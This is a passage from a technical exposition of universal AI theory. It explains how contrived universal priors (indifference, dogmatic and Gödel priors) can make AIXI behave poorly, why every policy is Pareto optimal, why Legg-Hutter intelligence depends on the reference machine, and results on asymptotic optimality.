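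If we instead judge policies by long-run average reward, the best average in the guessing environment is 1, and every computable policy averages 0. For the Prisoner's Dilemma with average payoffs, Fortnow and Whang prove that some fast computable strategy has a best reply but no computable reply within ε of it, for any ε below 1, even after a grace period. They report similar results for discounted games as the discount fraction approaches 1.

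Dargaj and Simonsen determine exactly which games with average payoffs contain a computable strategy that has best replies but none that is computable. The opponent must be able to punish the player by changing the most the player can earn in a round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this maximum is 4 if the opponent cooperates and 1 if the opponent defects. In Matching Pennies, the player can win against either move, so running the opponent's program and matching its next move is a computable best reply. Sequence prediction is similar, because past errors never reduce what later guesses can earn.

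Discounting guarantees a nearly optimal computable reply only when the player's beliefs are computable. Nachbar considers a player who gives positive probability to every computable strategy the opponent might use. No program can list all these strategies and nothing else, so these beliefs are not computable. He proves that in Matching Pennies and many other games, no computable deterministic strategy stays close to the best reply to these beliefs throughout the game. For any such strategy, some computable opponent beats it in every round, and the player's beliefs give that opponent positive probability. Against this opponent, the player comes to predict the moves correctly, but the strategy keeps choosing losing actions.

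## Priors that make AIXI behave badly

AIXI can do badly even in an environment with no opponent and no trap if its universal prior gives too much weight to the wrong environment. Leike and Hutter construct two priors with this effect, and Leike adds a third that disables a computable variant of AIXI.

### Why a bad prior can last

A bad prior only delays Solomonoff's predictor, because a false hypothesis loses weight whenever it causes an error. A false hypothesis can also affect an agent through its predictions about actions the agent never takes, and then the agent never gets data that count against the hypothesis.

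Suppose an agent pulls one of two levers at each step and considers two possible environments. In both, the left lever gives a reward of 0.5 as long as the right lever has never been pulled. In A, the right lever always gives a reward of 1. In B, pulling the right lever even once makes every reward 0 from then on. If the agent gives A a weight of 0.1 and B a weight of 0.9, its expected reward per step is 0.1 if it switches to the right lever and 0.5 if it stays with the left, so it pulls the left lever. Because this gives the same reward in A and B, it never changes the weights. If the real environment is A, the agent earns half of what it could forever.

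This agent never makes a wrong prediction about its own rewards. It expects 0.5 at each step and gets 0.5. AIXI also comes to predict its own rewards correctly, and this result is known as on-policy convergence because it concerns the policy that the agent is following. Write V(P, ν, h) for the value of policy P in environment ν from history h onwards. Let μ be any environment in the class, let P be any policy, and let hₜ be the history after P has acted in μ for t steps. Then, with probability 1,

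V(P, ξ, hₜ) − V(P, μ, hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞.

The first term is the expected value of continuing with P under the universal mixture ξ, updated on the history. The second is P's actual value in μ. Hutter proved a weaker version in 2005, in which the difference tends to zero on average over the possible histories, and Leike proved the version given here.

The proof starts from the same inequality as the regret bound for predictors. Given this inequality, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem implies that the mixture's probabilities for the whole future under P merge with the true ones. Values lie between 0 and 1, so the values computed from the two sets of probabilities differ by at most the largest difference between the probabilities.

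The theorem concerns a single policy, along the history that policy produces. It does not imply that the policy's value is close to the best value in μ. In the lever example, the policy's value is only half the best.

### The indifference prior

The first construction is for an agent with a finite lifetime m, so all discount weights after step m are zero. Leike and Hutter's Theorem 6 shows that, for such an agent, there is a universal prior under which every policy is optimal.

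Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, and let U be an ordinary universal machine that takes a program and the agent's actions and outputs observations and rewards. The new machine reads the first m bits of its program as a key and runs the rest on U. If the kth bit of the key is 1, it flips the agent's kth action before passing it to U. It passes actions after step m unchanged. The new machine is universal because, with a key of m zeros, it does exactly what U does.

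The universal mixture, like Solomonoff's prior, comes from running the machine on fair coin flips, so the key is random too. Let a be the agent's first m actions, let e be the first m observations and rewards, and let a ⊕ s be the actions after the key s has flipped some of them. The new mixture ξ′ is the average of the old one over all 2^m keys:

ξ′(e | a) = 2^(−m) Σₛ ξ(e | a ⊕ s) = 2^(−m) Σₛ ξ(e | s).

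The second equality holds because a ⊕ s runs through all strings of m bits as s does. The sum therefore contains the same terms whatever a is, so the agent's actions don't affect the probabilities of its observations and rewards.

For m = 1 there are two keys. Suppose the expected reward on U is 0.9 after action 0 and 0.3 after action 1, so AIXI with the ordinary prior chooses action 0. On the new machine, half of the weight belongs to programs that leave the action unchanged and half to programs that flip it. The expected reward is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6 for action 0 and 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.6 for action 1.

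Even with a longer lifetime, the agent cannot work out the key from its first few rewards, because each bit of the key affects only one action and knowing the earlier bits doesn't help it infer the next. All policies have the same value, so AIXI's behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties. The construction also works with more than two actions if they are numbered and the key shifts each one by a random amount, wrapping around from the last action to the first.

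The machine has to be built for a particular m. If we lengthen the agent's lifetime but keep the same machine, the first m actions still make no difference but the later ones do, so the theorem no longer holds.

### The dogmatic prior

The indifference prior permits any behaviour, while the dogmatic prior of Theorem 7 forces the agent to follow one chosen policy, even if the agent's lifetime is infinite.

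Let P be any computable deterministic policy, and let ε be a small positive number. The punishing environment ν behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture ξ as long as the agent takes the actions that P would take. From the first deviation onwards, every reward is 0. This environment belongs to the class, because P is computable and because ξ itself belongs to the class under the usual priors. The new mixture is

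ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

It is universal because it contains ξ, so every environment keeps at least a fraction ε/2 of its old weight.

The agent's choices depend only on the ratio of the two weights. The punishing environment's share is 1/(1 + ε) and the ordinary mixture's is ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.91 and 0.09 if ε is 0.1. These shares stay the same as long as the agent follows P, because both components then give the same probability to everything it observes.

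Suppose that the agent has followed P so far and that, under the ordinary mixture, P's expected value from here on is more than 0.1.

| Next action | Value in the punishing environment (share 0.909) | Value in the ordinary mixture (share 0.091) | Value in the new mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one P takes | more than 0.1 | more than 0.1 | more than 0.1 |
| Any other | 0 | at most 1 | at most 0.091 |

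P's action is therefore the only optimal one, even if the ordinary mixture assigns probability 1 to another action earning the maximum reward forever. For any ε, deviating is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε, while following P is worth more than ε. Leike and Hutter call the prior dogmatic because the threat of "hell" keeps AIXI following P, whatever P is.

The condition that P's value exceeds ε concerns P's expected value under the ordinary mixture ξ, given the history so far, not the rewards P has already earned or its true value in the real environment. By on-policy convergence, this expected value approaches the true value while the agent follows P, so if the true value stays well above ε, the condition holds from some point on. It may fail early on, when there is little data, but a smaller ε makes this less likely.

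If the expectation drops to ε or below, AIXI may deviate. A single positive reward after the deviation rules out the punishing environment, and AIXI continues with the ordinary mixture. But if the first rewards after the deviation are 0, they strengthen AIXI's belief in the punishing environment, which assigns them probability 1.

### Copying a policy closely

Corollary 8 removes the condition on P's expected value. For any computable policy P and any margin, there is a universal prior for which AIXI's value is within that margin of P's value in every environment, including incomputable ones.

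With a discount fraction of 0.9 and a margin of 0.01, AIXI only has to copy P for the first 44 steps. After any history of at most 44 steps, P has positive value under the ordinary mixture, because the mixture always includes some environments that give reward from then on. There are finitely many such histories, so these values have a positive minimum. If ε is smaller than that minimum, the condition of Theorem 7 holds throughout the 44 steps, whatever happens to the agent.

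The required ε may be extremely small. Suppose each step has four possible combinations of observation and reward. A program can store any series of 44 combinations in 88 bits, output them, and then give a reward of 1 forever. If the rest of its code takes c bits, P's expected value under the ordinary mixture is always at least 2^(−88−c), so any ε below this is small enough. AIXI would then copy P for 44 steps even if every reward was 0.

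Corollary 9 covers agents with a finite lifetime m. For every policy P, there is a universal prior under which P's action is the only optimal one after every history that P can produce in fewer than m steps. P doesn't have to be computable, because a finite table can list its actions for all histories up to that length. This result differs from the indifference prior, which makes all policies optimal at once.

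### Bandits, decision processes and sequence prediction

Dogmatic priors also make AIXI fail at simple tasks. In a bandit problem, each action, or "arm", gives random rewards whose probabilities never change. Suppose the first arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 20 per cent and the second with probability 90 per cent. If AIXI has a dogmatic prior for the policy "always pull the first arm", it can keep pulling that arm forever, because the expected value of doing so approaches 0.2 and deviating appears to be worth less than 0.1. An unlucky run at the start could push the expected value below ε and let the agent deviate, but choosing a small enough ε makes the probability of this ever happening arbitrarily low.

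In a Markov decision process, the next observation and reward depend only on the current state and action. In such a process, AIXI can get stuck in any loop with a positive expected reward. For example, a robot might walk back and forth between two rooms that give a reward of 0.2 per step and never enter a third room that gives a reward of 1.

In a sequence prediction task, Leike and Hutter consider a policy that gets every third bit right. Such a policy could contain a program for the sequence and give the wrong bit at all other steps. Its average reward is 1/3, and with a discount factor of 0.9 its value never falls below 0.29. AIXI with a dogmatic prior for this policy also gets only a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half of them right.

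AIXI observes every bit of the sequence, and its mixture comes to predict the next bit with near certainty. It still gives the wrong answer two times out of three, because the right answer would deviate from the policy.

AIXI does succeed in sequence prediction if it cares only about the next reward, an exception that Leike and Hutter take from Hutter's 2005 book. When the policy is about to guess wrong, following it will earn nothing at the next step, so the agent loses nothing by guessing right instead. The reward of 1 that follows then rules out the punishing environment. An agent that looks further ahead would risk losing the rewards that the policy will earn at later steps.

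A Bayesian agent with a different class of environments from AIXI's can have the same problem if, for every environment, the class also contains a copy that behaves identically while the agent follows P and gives no reward after a deviation. Leike builds a dogmatic prior from these copies by giving them a total weight of 1 − ε and the originals a weight of ε. This version does not need the mixture itself to be in the class.

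In some classes of environments, a bad prior does not stop the agent from eventually performing well. In an ergodic decision process, for example, the agent can always get back to any state, so there are no traps. If the agent's mixture contains only ergodic processes, and the agent looks further ahead over time, its value approaches the best possible one whatever the prior weights are. But this result requires the agent to assume from the start that no mistake is permanent.

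### Priors in small gridworlds

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes experiments with simplified versions of AIXI and related agents. The environment is a square grid of tiles, each of which is empty, a wall or a reward dispenser. The agent starts in the top left corner, and at each step it moves in one of four directions or stands still. It can sense only which adjacent tiles are walls, so dispensers look the same as empty tiles. The agent loses 1 point for walking over an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall, while a dispenser gives 100 points with a fixed probability. The best policy is to find the dispenser with the highest probability of giving points and stay there.

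*AIXIjs* (Aslanides, 2016) compares agents with different priors on a 10-by-10 grid with a single dispenser, which gives a reward with 75 per cent probability. One agent's hypotheses differ only in where the dispenser is. A second agent treats every tile separately and gives each one a high initial probability of being a dispenser. The second agent had a lower average reward because finding the dispenser did not change its beliefs about the other tiles, so it kept exploring when there was nothing left to find.

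Another comparison used a maze with the dispenser at one of the "simplest" locations, those closest to the start. An agent that gave equal weight to all locations overestimated the probability of remote ones, and it explored most, but not all, of the area near the start before moving deeper into the maze. An agent that always acted on the simplest hypothesis not yet ruled out checked the tiles one by one in a fixed order.

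These priors lead to wasted effort, but they contain no threats, and a dogmatic prior could do much more harm in the same grid. To apply Theorem 7, we rescale the rewards so that −10 becomes 0 and 100 becomes 1. Walking over an empty tile then earns about 0.08 per step, and staying on the dispenser earns about 0.77 on average. Let P be the policy of walking back and forth between two tiles the agent knows are empty, and let ε be 0.05. Deviating is then worth at most 0.05/1.05, or about 0.048, which is less than 0.08, so the agent would walk back and forth forever. On this scale, it would earn about a tenth of what it would earn by staying on the dispenser.

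### The Gödel prior

The third prior affects AIXItl, Hutter's computable variant of AIXI. AIXItl is meant to do at least as well as any policy whose program has at most l bits and runs for at most t steps per action, provided there is a short enough proof that the program is reliable. The program must output a number along with each action, and it is reliable if this number never exceeds its policy's value in the universal mixture.

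AIXItl first goes through all proofs up to a certain length in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic. It collects every program of at most l bits that one of these proofs shows to be reliable. At each time step, it runs each collected program for at most t computation steps and takes the action that comes with the highest number.

Leike's Gödel prior ensures that AIXItl never collects any programs. It is based on a machine that works as follows at time step k.

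1. Search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic for k steps.
2. If the search has found one, output the number 2, whatever the program is.
3. Otherwise, run the program as the ordinary machine U would.

If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the search never finds anything, and the new machine gives the same output as U for every program. The weights of all environments therefore stay the same, and so does AIXI.

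But Peano arithmetic, if it is consistent, cannot prove that the search will never succeed, because that would amount to proving its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. It can prove that if the search ever succeeded, no program would be reliable, since every program would then output 2 and no value is greater than 1. So if it could prove that some program is reliable, it could also prove that the search never succeeds. There is therefore no proof that any program is reliable, and AIXItl has no program to take an action from, however large t, l and the permitted proof length are.

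AIXItl can withstand this machine if it uses a stronger formal system that can prove the consistency of Peano arithmetic, but a machine that searches for contradictions in the stronger system would disable it again. The weakness comes from AIXItl's reliance on proofs, and other computable approximations do not share it. Leike recommends stopping one of the limit-computable approximations to AIXI after a fixed time, which requires no proofs. The indifference and dogmatic priors remain a problem for computable agents.

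### How contrived the machines are

All three machines are artificial, and one could reply that nobody would choose them. One way to measure how far each is from an ordinary machine U is to count the extra bits it needs to run U's programs and the extra bits U needs to run its programs. Leike gives upper bounds on these counts, where O(1) is a fixed number of bits and K(U) is the length of the shortest program that makes U imitate itself.

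| Prior | Extra bits to run the bad machine on U | Extra bits to run U on the bad machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | K(U) + K(m) + O(1) | m |
| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(P) + K(ε) + O(1) | −log₂ ε, rounded up |
| Gödel | K(U) + K(Peano arithmetic) + O(1) | 0 |

The objection is strongest against the indifference prior. For a lifetime of 1,000 steps, its universal machine must read a 1,000-bit key before it can run anything, so even the simplest environment needs a program longer than 1,000 bits.

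The dogmatic prior is much closer to an ordinary one. If ε is 0.1, −log₂ ε is about 3.3, so running U on the dogmatic machine takes at most 4 extra bits. This assumes the ordinary mixture has weight ε. With the weight of ε/2 used in the original proof, the limit is 5 bits. The number of extra bits needed to run the dogmatic machine on U depends mainly on the length of P, which is very short for a policy such as "always pull the first arm".

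A difference of 4 bits raises the limit on a predictor's errors by at most 4 on any computable sequence, but it can make an agent permanently choose an arm that gives a reward 20 per cent of the time over one that gives a reward 90 per cent of the time. No invariance theorem like the one for Kolmogorov complexity can hold for AIXI.

Four bits are not enough to make the agent always follow P, however. With ε at 0.1, the agent follows P only while the expected value under the ordinary mixture is above 0.1. To make AIXI copy P for 44 steps in every environment, as in the example for Corollary 8, ε has to be so small that the guaranteed limit rises from 4 bits to more than 88.

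One could accept only machines within a few bits of U in both directions, but the result would then depend on the choice of U, and finding a natural reference machine is an unsolved problem.

The objection is correct that the theorems show only that some universal machines have such a bias. On a machine chosen for other reasons, an equally simple threat against following P may roughly cancel the threat against deviating from it, as with the two heaven-or-hell environments. Universality alone does not ensure this cancellation, because the dogmatic machine is also universal.

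## Why every policy is Pareto optimal and intelligence scores depend on the machine

Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) that AIXI is Pareto optimal. A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy dominates it, that is, does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in at least one. AIXI has this property for every universal prior, including dogmatic priors that can make it pull the worse arm of a bandit forever.

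Hutter considered Pareto optimality a natural requirement for an optimal policy. AIXI cannot be the best policy in every environment, because a policy tailored to one environment can beat it there, though that policy will probably do worse in others. But if some policy did better than AIXI in one environment and no worse in any other, AIXI would not be optimal.

The proof uses the fact that a policy's value in the universal mixture is the weighted sum of its values in the individual environments. If a policy dominated AIXI, its value would be at least as high as AIXI's in every environment and higher in at least one. Since every weight is positive, its value in the mixture would also be higher, which is impossible because AIXI by definition has the highest value in the mixture. The argument works for any class of environments and any positive weights.

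Leike and Hutter prove in Theorem 18 of their paper that in any class containing every computable environment, all policies are Pareto optimal, including the policy of always doing nothing.

### Environments that defend a policy

Let P be a deterministic policy, and suppose that a rival policy Q dominates it.

1. Q has a higher value than P in some environment, so there must be a history that both can produce and after which they act differently, early enough for the remaining rewards to count. Take the shortest such history, and let k be the step that follows it.
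2. Build an environment that replays the observations and rewards of this history during the first k − 1 steps.
3. If the agent takes P's action at step k, every reward from then on is 1. If it takes any other action, every reward from then on is 0.
4. P and Q get the same rewards up to step k − 1, and after that P gets 1 at every step and Q gets 0. P has the higher value in this environment, so Q does not dominate it.

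The environment is computable even if P is not, because its program needs to store only a finite history and one action. Leike and Hutter call such environments "buddy environments" because they favor P over its rivals.

Suppose the agent can see a lamp and can either wait or press a button. P always waits. Q waits until the lamp comes on and then presses the button, which earns reward in many environments. The shortest history after which they differ might be a single step in which the agent waits, the lamp comes on, and the reward is 0. The environment that favors P turns the lamp on at the first step and gives a reward of 0. It then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent waits at the second step, and 0 forever if it presses the button. With a discount fraction of 0.9, P has a value of 0.9 and Q has a value of 0.

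A more careful rival might press the button only after a screen displays a message that pressing it earns rewards. This does not help, because some environment displays the same message and then punishes pressing.

P's advantage in its buddy environment is also never smaller than Q's advantage elsewhere. The two policies act alike until step k, so in any environment their values can differ by at most the share of the discount weights that remains from step k onwards. In the buddy environment, they differ by exactly that share. P is still Pareto optimal even if Q does better in many ordinary environments and worse only in a few strange ones, because Pareto optimality does not depend on how many environments favor each policy or how plausible those environments are.

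### Classes in which the criterion is trivial

The environment in the lamp example has only four states: the first step, the second step, and the two endless series of rewards. Leike and Hutter point out that finitely many states are always enough, so Pareto optimality is also trivial in classes much smaller than the class of all computable environments. The agent may not be able to tell the states apart from its observations, since the same observation can occur several times in the history.

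The proof needs the class to contain, for every finite history and every possible next action, an environment that can produce that history and in which that action then leads to the most reward. The punishment for other actions need not be permanent. With geometric discounting, the environment could give a reward of 1 for P's action at step k, 0 for any other action, and the same rewards to every policy afterwards. Excluding environments in which one mistake ruins all later rewards would therefore not be enough to make the criterion useful.

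Pareto optimality does exclude policies when the class of environments lacks these, as in the class containing only A and B from the earlier two-action example. In A, only going left gives reward, while in B, going right gives reward and going left leads to a trap. Always going right has a value of 0 in A and 1 in B. A policy that starts by going right but switches to left if the first reward is 0 has a value of 0.9 in A and 1 in B, so it dominates always going right.

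We can now add environments that keep this policy from being dominated. In C₁, going right gives a reward of 0 once and then 1 forever, while going left even once makes every reward from then on 0. C₂ is the same except that the first two rewards are 0.

| Policy | A | B | C₁ | C₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always right | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Right, then left after one reward of 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
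| Right, then left after two rewards of 0 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

Once C₁ is added, the policy that switches after one reward of 0 no longer dominates "always right", but the policy that switches after two still does. Adding C₂ rules out that policy too, but not the one that switches after three. If we add Cₙ for every n, no policy dominates "always right", because any policy that does as well in all of these environments must keep going right however many zeros it sees.

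Decision theorists usually treat discarding dominated options as only the first step in a decision. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, report near-consensus that dominated options should be discarded if identifying them uses no resources. They add that choosing among the remaining options is fundamentally difficult and that no single method is best. In the class of all computable environments, no policy is dominated, so the first step removes nothing and the whole problem of choosing a policy remains.

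### Policies that toss coins

Leike extended Theorem 18 to randomised policies. If policies P and Q give different probabilities to actions after some history, P must give some action a higher probability than Q does, since both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The environment replays the history and then rewards that action.

The environment in Leike's proof replays the observations and rewards of a chosen history regardless of the agent's actions. This is not quite enough for randomised policies. Such a policy may reach step k after a different series of actions, and Q may then be more likely than P to take the rewarded action. The proof works if the environment also gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from the chosen history.

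Suppose both policies wait at the first step with probability 0.8. Once the lamp is on, P waits with probability 0.6 and Q with probability 0.5. The corrected environment gives a reward of 1 from the second step onwards only if the agent waits both times. P does this with probability 0.48 and Q with probability 0.40. With a discount fraction of 0.9, their values are 0.432 and 0.36, so Q does not dominate P.

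### Weighing gains against losses

Hutter already regarded Pareto optimality as only a necessary condition for being optimal. In practice, he noted, one may want a large improvement in many environments even if it costs a little in a few others. He therefore defined a stricter property, balanced Pareto optimality, which uses the weights of the universal prior. Write V(P, ν) for the value of P in ν from the start. P is balanced Pareto optimal if, for every rival Q,

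Σ w(ν) [V(P, ν) − V(Q, ν)] ≥ 0.

AIXI has this property, which limits what any rival can gain over it. Suppose a rival does worse than AIXI in only one environment, which has weight 2^(−10), and loses 0.01 there. The rival can gain at most 0.08 in an environment with weight 2^(−13), because that weight is eight times smaller. It can gain at most 0.00125 in an environment with weight 2^(−7).

The same sum gives a measure of intelligence. In 2007, Legg and Hutter defined intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The Legg-Hutter intelligence of a policy, in the version that Leike and Hutter use, is

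Υ(P) = Σ w(ν) V(P, ν) = V(P, ξ),

which is its value in the universal mixture ξ. The sum in the definition of balanced Pareto optimality equals Υ(P) − Υ(Q), so a policy is balanced Pareto optimal exactly when no other policy has a higher score. AIXI has the highest score because it maximises value in ξ.

Unlike Pareto optimality, the score distinguishes between policies, but only through the weights. In the class with only A and B, starting left and starting right (and switching if the first reward is 0) are both Pareto optimal. Which one scores higher depends on whether A's weight is below or above 10/11.

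### Which scores policies can reach

No policy can score exactly 0 or 1, because one computable environment gives a reward of 1 at every step, another gives 0 at every step, and both have positive weight. A counterpart of AIXI that minimises expected reward gets the lowest score. Leike and Hutter remark that scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high, since replacing every reward r by 1 − r turns one task into the other.

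Although AIXI is not computable, computable policies can come as close as we like to its score, or to the score of any other policy. Leike and Hutter's Theorem 11 proves this with a lookup table that stores the target policy's actions for the first k steps, after which the computable policy can do anything, such as repeat one action forever. With a discount fraction of 0.9, a table for 44 steps brings the score within 0.01 of AIXI's, because later rewards add so little to the score. With a fraction of 0.999, the table has to cover about 4,600 steps.

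Such a table is impractical. If each step has four possible combinations of observation and reward, a table for 44 steps needs about 10^26 entries. The theorem guarantees that a correct table exists, but gives no method for filling it in. The theorem also shows how much the score depends on the discounting, since a policy can get within 0.01 of the maximum even if it stops responding to its environment after 44 steps.

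Deterministic policies cannot reach every score between the lowest and the highest. In Remark 12, Leike and Hutter give 0.1 per cent of the weight to an ordinary universal mixture and 99.9 per cent to a heaven-or-hell environment, in which the first action decides whether all rewards are 1 or all are 0. A deterministic policy scores above 0.999 if it takes the right first action and below 0.001 otherwise.

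Randomised policies can achieve the scores in the gap. In *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, Alexander, Quarel and colleagues (2023) consider an agent that randomly picks one of several policies at the start and follows it from then on. Policies in the theory have no private memory to store the choice, but they show how to get the same expected rewards without it. At each step, the combined policy uses its past actions to update the probability that it is following each original policy, and chooses its next action accordingly. Its value in every environment is the weighted average of the original policies' values. Its score is the same weighted average of their scores, so it never exceeds the best of them. In the example from Remark 12, an equal mixture of a policy that goes to heaven and one that goes to hell scores about one half.

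### Three ways to reverse the ranking

Leike and Hutter derive three results for the case where the universal mixture that defines the score differs from the one AIXI maximises. All three use the fact that combining a universal mixture with any environment in the class, with positive rational weights that sum to at most 1, gives another universal mixture.

Corollary 13 shows that, for a fixed intelligence measure, we can choose a universal prior that brings AIXI's score as close as we like to the lowest possible score. For example, suppose we want AIXI to score within 0.02 of the minimum. By Theorem 11, some computable policy scores within 0.01 of it. We can then choose a dogmatic prior that makes AIXI copy this policy so closely that their values differ by less than 0.01 in every environment. This AIXI still maximises value in its own universal mixture, even though it scores close to the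 minimum on the original measure.

Corollary 14 keeps AIXI the same but changes the machine used to score it. The construction starts with an ordinary universal machine U and the AIXI based on it. A new machine reads the first seven bits of its program. If all seven are ones, it runs the rest of the program on U. Otherwise, it simulates the heaven-or-hell environment that punishes AIXI's first action. On random input, this environment has weight 127/128, so AIXI scores at most 1/128, while every deterministic policy that starts with a different action scores at least 127/128. The new machine is still universal and needs only seven extra bits to run any program for U.

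Corollary 15 shows that any computable policy P can be nearly the most intelligent one if the prior is chosen to suit it. Under a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI's value is within any chosen margin of P's in every environment, including the universal mixture that defines the intelligence score under that prior. AIXI has the highest such score, so P's score is within the margin of the maximum. Leike and Hutter's example is a measure on which "do nothing" is almost the best policy.

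A score close to the maximum does not by itself mean much. If we gave 99 per cent of the weight to the environment in which every reward is 1, all policies would score within 0.01 of each other. The dogmatic prior has a stronger effect because it lowers the scores of policies that depart from P early on. It leaves P's own score unchanged, since the punishing environment treats P exactly as the ordinary mixture does. If P is the policy of doing nothing and scores 0.2 on the ordinary measure, it also scores 0.2 on the dogmatic one, where no policy scores much higher.

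We can also rig the measure so that a chosen policy gets a high score. The seven-bit machine can send the agent to heaven for doing nothing at the first step and to hell for anything else. "Do nothing" then scores above 0.99, but so does every other policy that starts by doing nothing. This construction also works for uncomputable policies.

### Whether the score is objective

From these results, Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, although they allow that it may still serve as a gold standard. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Hutter and Legg, still use the measure to describe a scale of machine intelligence from human level to AIXI, which they treat as the upper limit. They write that the preference for simple environments is "not an arbitrary choice"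 because it is mathematically motivated by algorithmic information theory.

They also note that AIXI is optimal on average under its prior, not in each environment. They describe their use of the score as "not literal" and intend it to ground an informal idea of intelligence. They accept that one may question whether average performance over all computable worlds is relevant to systems meant to be useful in ours, and that the choice of universal machine may matter in practice.

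Once we fix the machine, the class of environments and the discounting, every policy has a definite score, even if nobody can compute it, so whether one policy scores higher than another is a mathematical fact. No policy scores higher than the AIXI based on that machine, so Genewein and colleagues are correct to call AIXI the upper limit. But as they note, this is true by definition, because the score is the quantity that AIXI maximises. AIXI's top score is therefore no reason to prefer it to an AIXI based on another machine, which is the upper limit on a different scale.

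Alexander and colleagues prove that, under weak technical conditions, any measure that adds up weighted performance across environments is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to performance in a single environment. For Legg-Hutter intelligence, that environment is the universal mixture. Choosing the machine therefore amounts to choosing the one environment in which we test every policy.

Scores can change only by a limited factor between universal machines, because one machine can simulate another with a fixed number of extra bits. If the second machine needs seven extra bits to run the first one's programs, every environment retains at least 1/128 of its weight, so every policy retains at least 1/128 of its score. But this only guarantees that a policy scoring 0.99 on the first machine will score about 0.008 on the second. In the example for Corollary 14, AIXI's score falls by exactly this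 factor.

Dominitz and Manski object to the weighting for a different reason. They welcome judging intelligence by the quality of decisions in many environments, but know of no serious foundation for the belief that simple environments are more likely than complex ones. They also find "simplicity" vague. Defining it by program length makes it precise, but that length depends on the machine that runs the program.

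Their first objection has a limited answer. Only finitely many environments have descriptions below any given length, and the weights add up to at most 1, so the weights must tend to zero as complexity increases. Any prior that covers the whole class therefore favours simplicity in this weak sense. But this doesn't determine the weights of any finite number of environments, and the rigged measures need only one environment with a large weight. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) makes a similar point about the search for natural machines, arguing that no class of universal machines well suited to induction can allow arbitrary weights.

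Genewein and colleagues suggest that the practical remedy may be to train an approximate universal predictor or agent on as much data as possible from interesting sources. Data can remove a particular threat, such as the dogmatic prior's punishment for departing from a policy, if they show an agent departing from it and then being rewarded. But for a record of any length, some universal machine gives most of its weight to an environment that replays the record and then punishes whatever AIXI does next.

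## Optimality in the long run

All policies are Pareto optimal over the computable environments, and Legg-Hutter intelligence depends on the machine that sets the weights. Another approach drops the weights and requires an agent to eventually perform as well as possible in every environment in the class. Aslanides notes that this requirement can apply only in the limit, because the time an agent needs to learn depends on the environment.

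Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two versions. Let hₜ be the history after a policy P has acted in the environment μ for t steps, and let V*(μ, hₜ) be the highest value that any policy can get in μ from that history onwards. The gap at step t is

dₜ = V*(μ, hₜ) − V(P, μ, hₜ).

P is strongly asymptotically optimal if dₜ tends to 0 with probability 1 in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average (d₁ + … + dₜ)/t tends to 0 with probability 1 in every environment of the class. Suppose the gap dₜ is 1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 0 at all others. The average gap is 0.01 over the first thousand steps and tends to 0, so P can be weakly asymptotically optimal, but it is not strongly so because the gap keeps returning to 1.

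Both values in the gap are calculated from the history the agent has reached, including its mistakes. In the earlier two-action example, an agent that goes left in environment B gets a reward of 0 forever. No policy could do better from there, so the gap stays at 0. A benchmark that started from the first step would be too strict, since no policy gets the best value in both heaven-or-hell environments.

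### Why a deterministic agent fails the strong standard

Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal over all computable environments, whether or not the policy is computable. Their proof uses two actions, "up" and "down". In the environment μ, going up always earns ½ and going down always earns 0, so the best policy always goes up.

Suppose that P is deterministic and strongly asymptotically optimal, and that the discount fraction is 0.9. If P went down three times in a row, its value at the start of those steps would be at most 0.729 × ½, or about 0.36, while the best value is 0.5. If this happened infinitely often, the gap would not tend to 0. So there is a step T after which P never goes down three times in a row in μ.

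The second environment, ν, is the same as μ before step T. From step T on, going up still earns ½ and going down earns 0 until the agent goes down three times in a row. The third of those moves and every later move down earn 1. P gets the same rewards in ν as in μ, so it takes the same actions and never finds the higher reward. Its value from step T on is at most 0.5, while always going down has a value of 0.81. For other computable discount weights, the proof uses a run of moves with about a quarter of the remaining weight, and the gap is always at least ¼.

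The program for ν only needs to contain the number T. T does not have to be computable from P, so the proof also covers incomputable policies. The proof works because a deterministic agent responds to μ with one fixed sequence of actions. Either that sequence contains a last exploration, and ν can place a reward after it that the agent never finds, or the agent keeps exploring forever and μ penalizes it each time.

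The argument requires the class to contain a version of ν for every possible T, so it fails when the class is finite. Peter Sunehag and Hutter's *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) describes an agent that eventually acts optimally at every step in any finite class of deterministic environments. The agent acts on the most favourable environment that the history has not yet ruled out. If it receives less reward than that environment would give, the environment is ruled out, and this can happen only finitely many times.

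A weaker standard requires only that the gap eventually stay below some tolerance. Deterministic policies fail this too, for every tolerance below ¼. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites the 2011 theorem for this result, but the proof above does not quite establish it. With a tolerance of 0.2, an agent could continue to go down three times in a row from time to time, losing only 0.14 in μ, and would find the reward in ν. The result follows instead from a pair of environments that Laurent Orseau used against AIXI.

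### Why AIXI fails even the weak standard

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal over all computable environments. Orseau disproved this in 2010, and his proof applies to every universal prior, not only to dogmatic ones.

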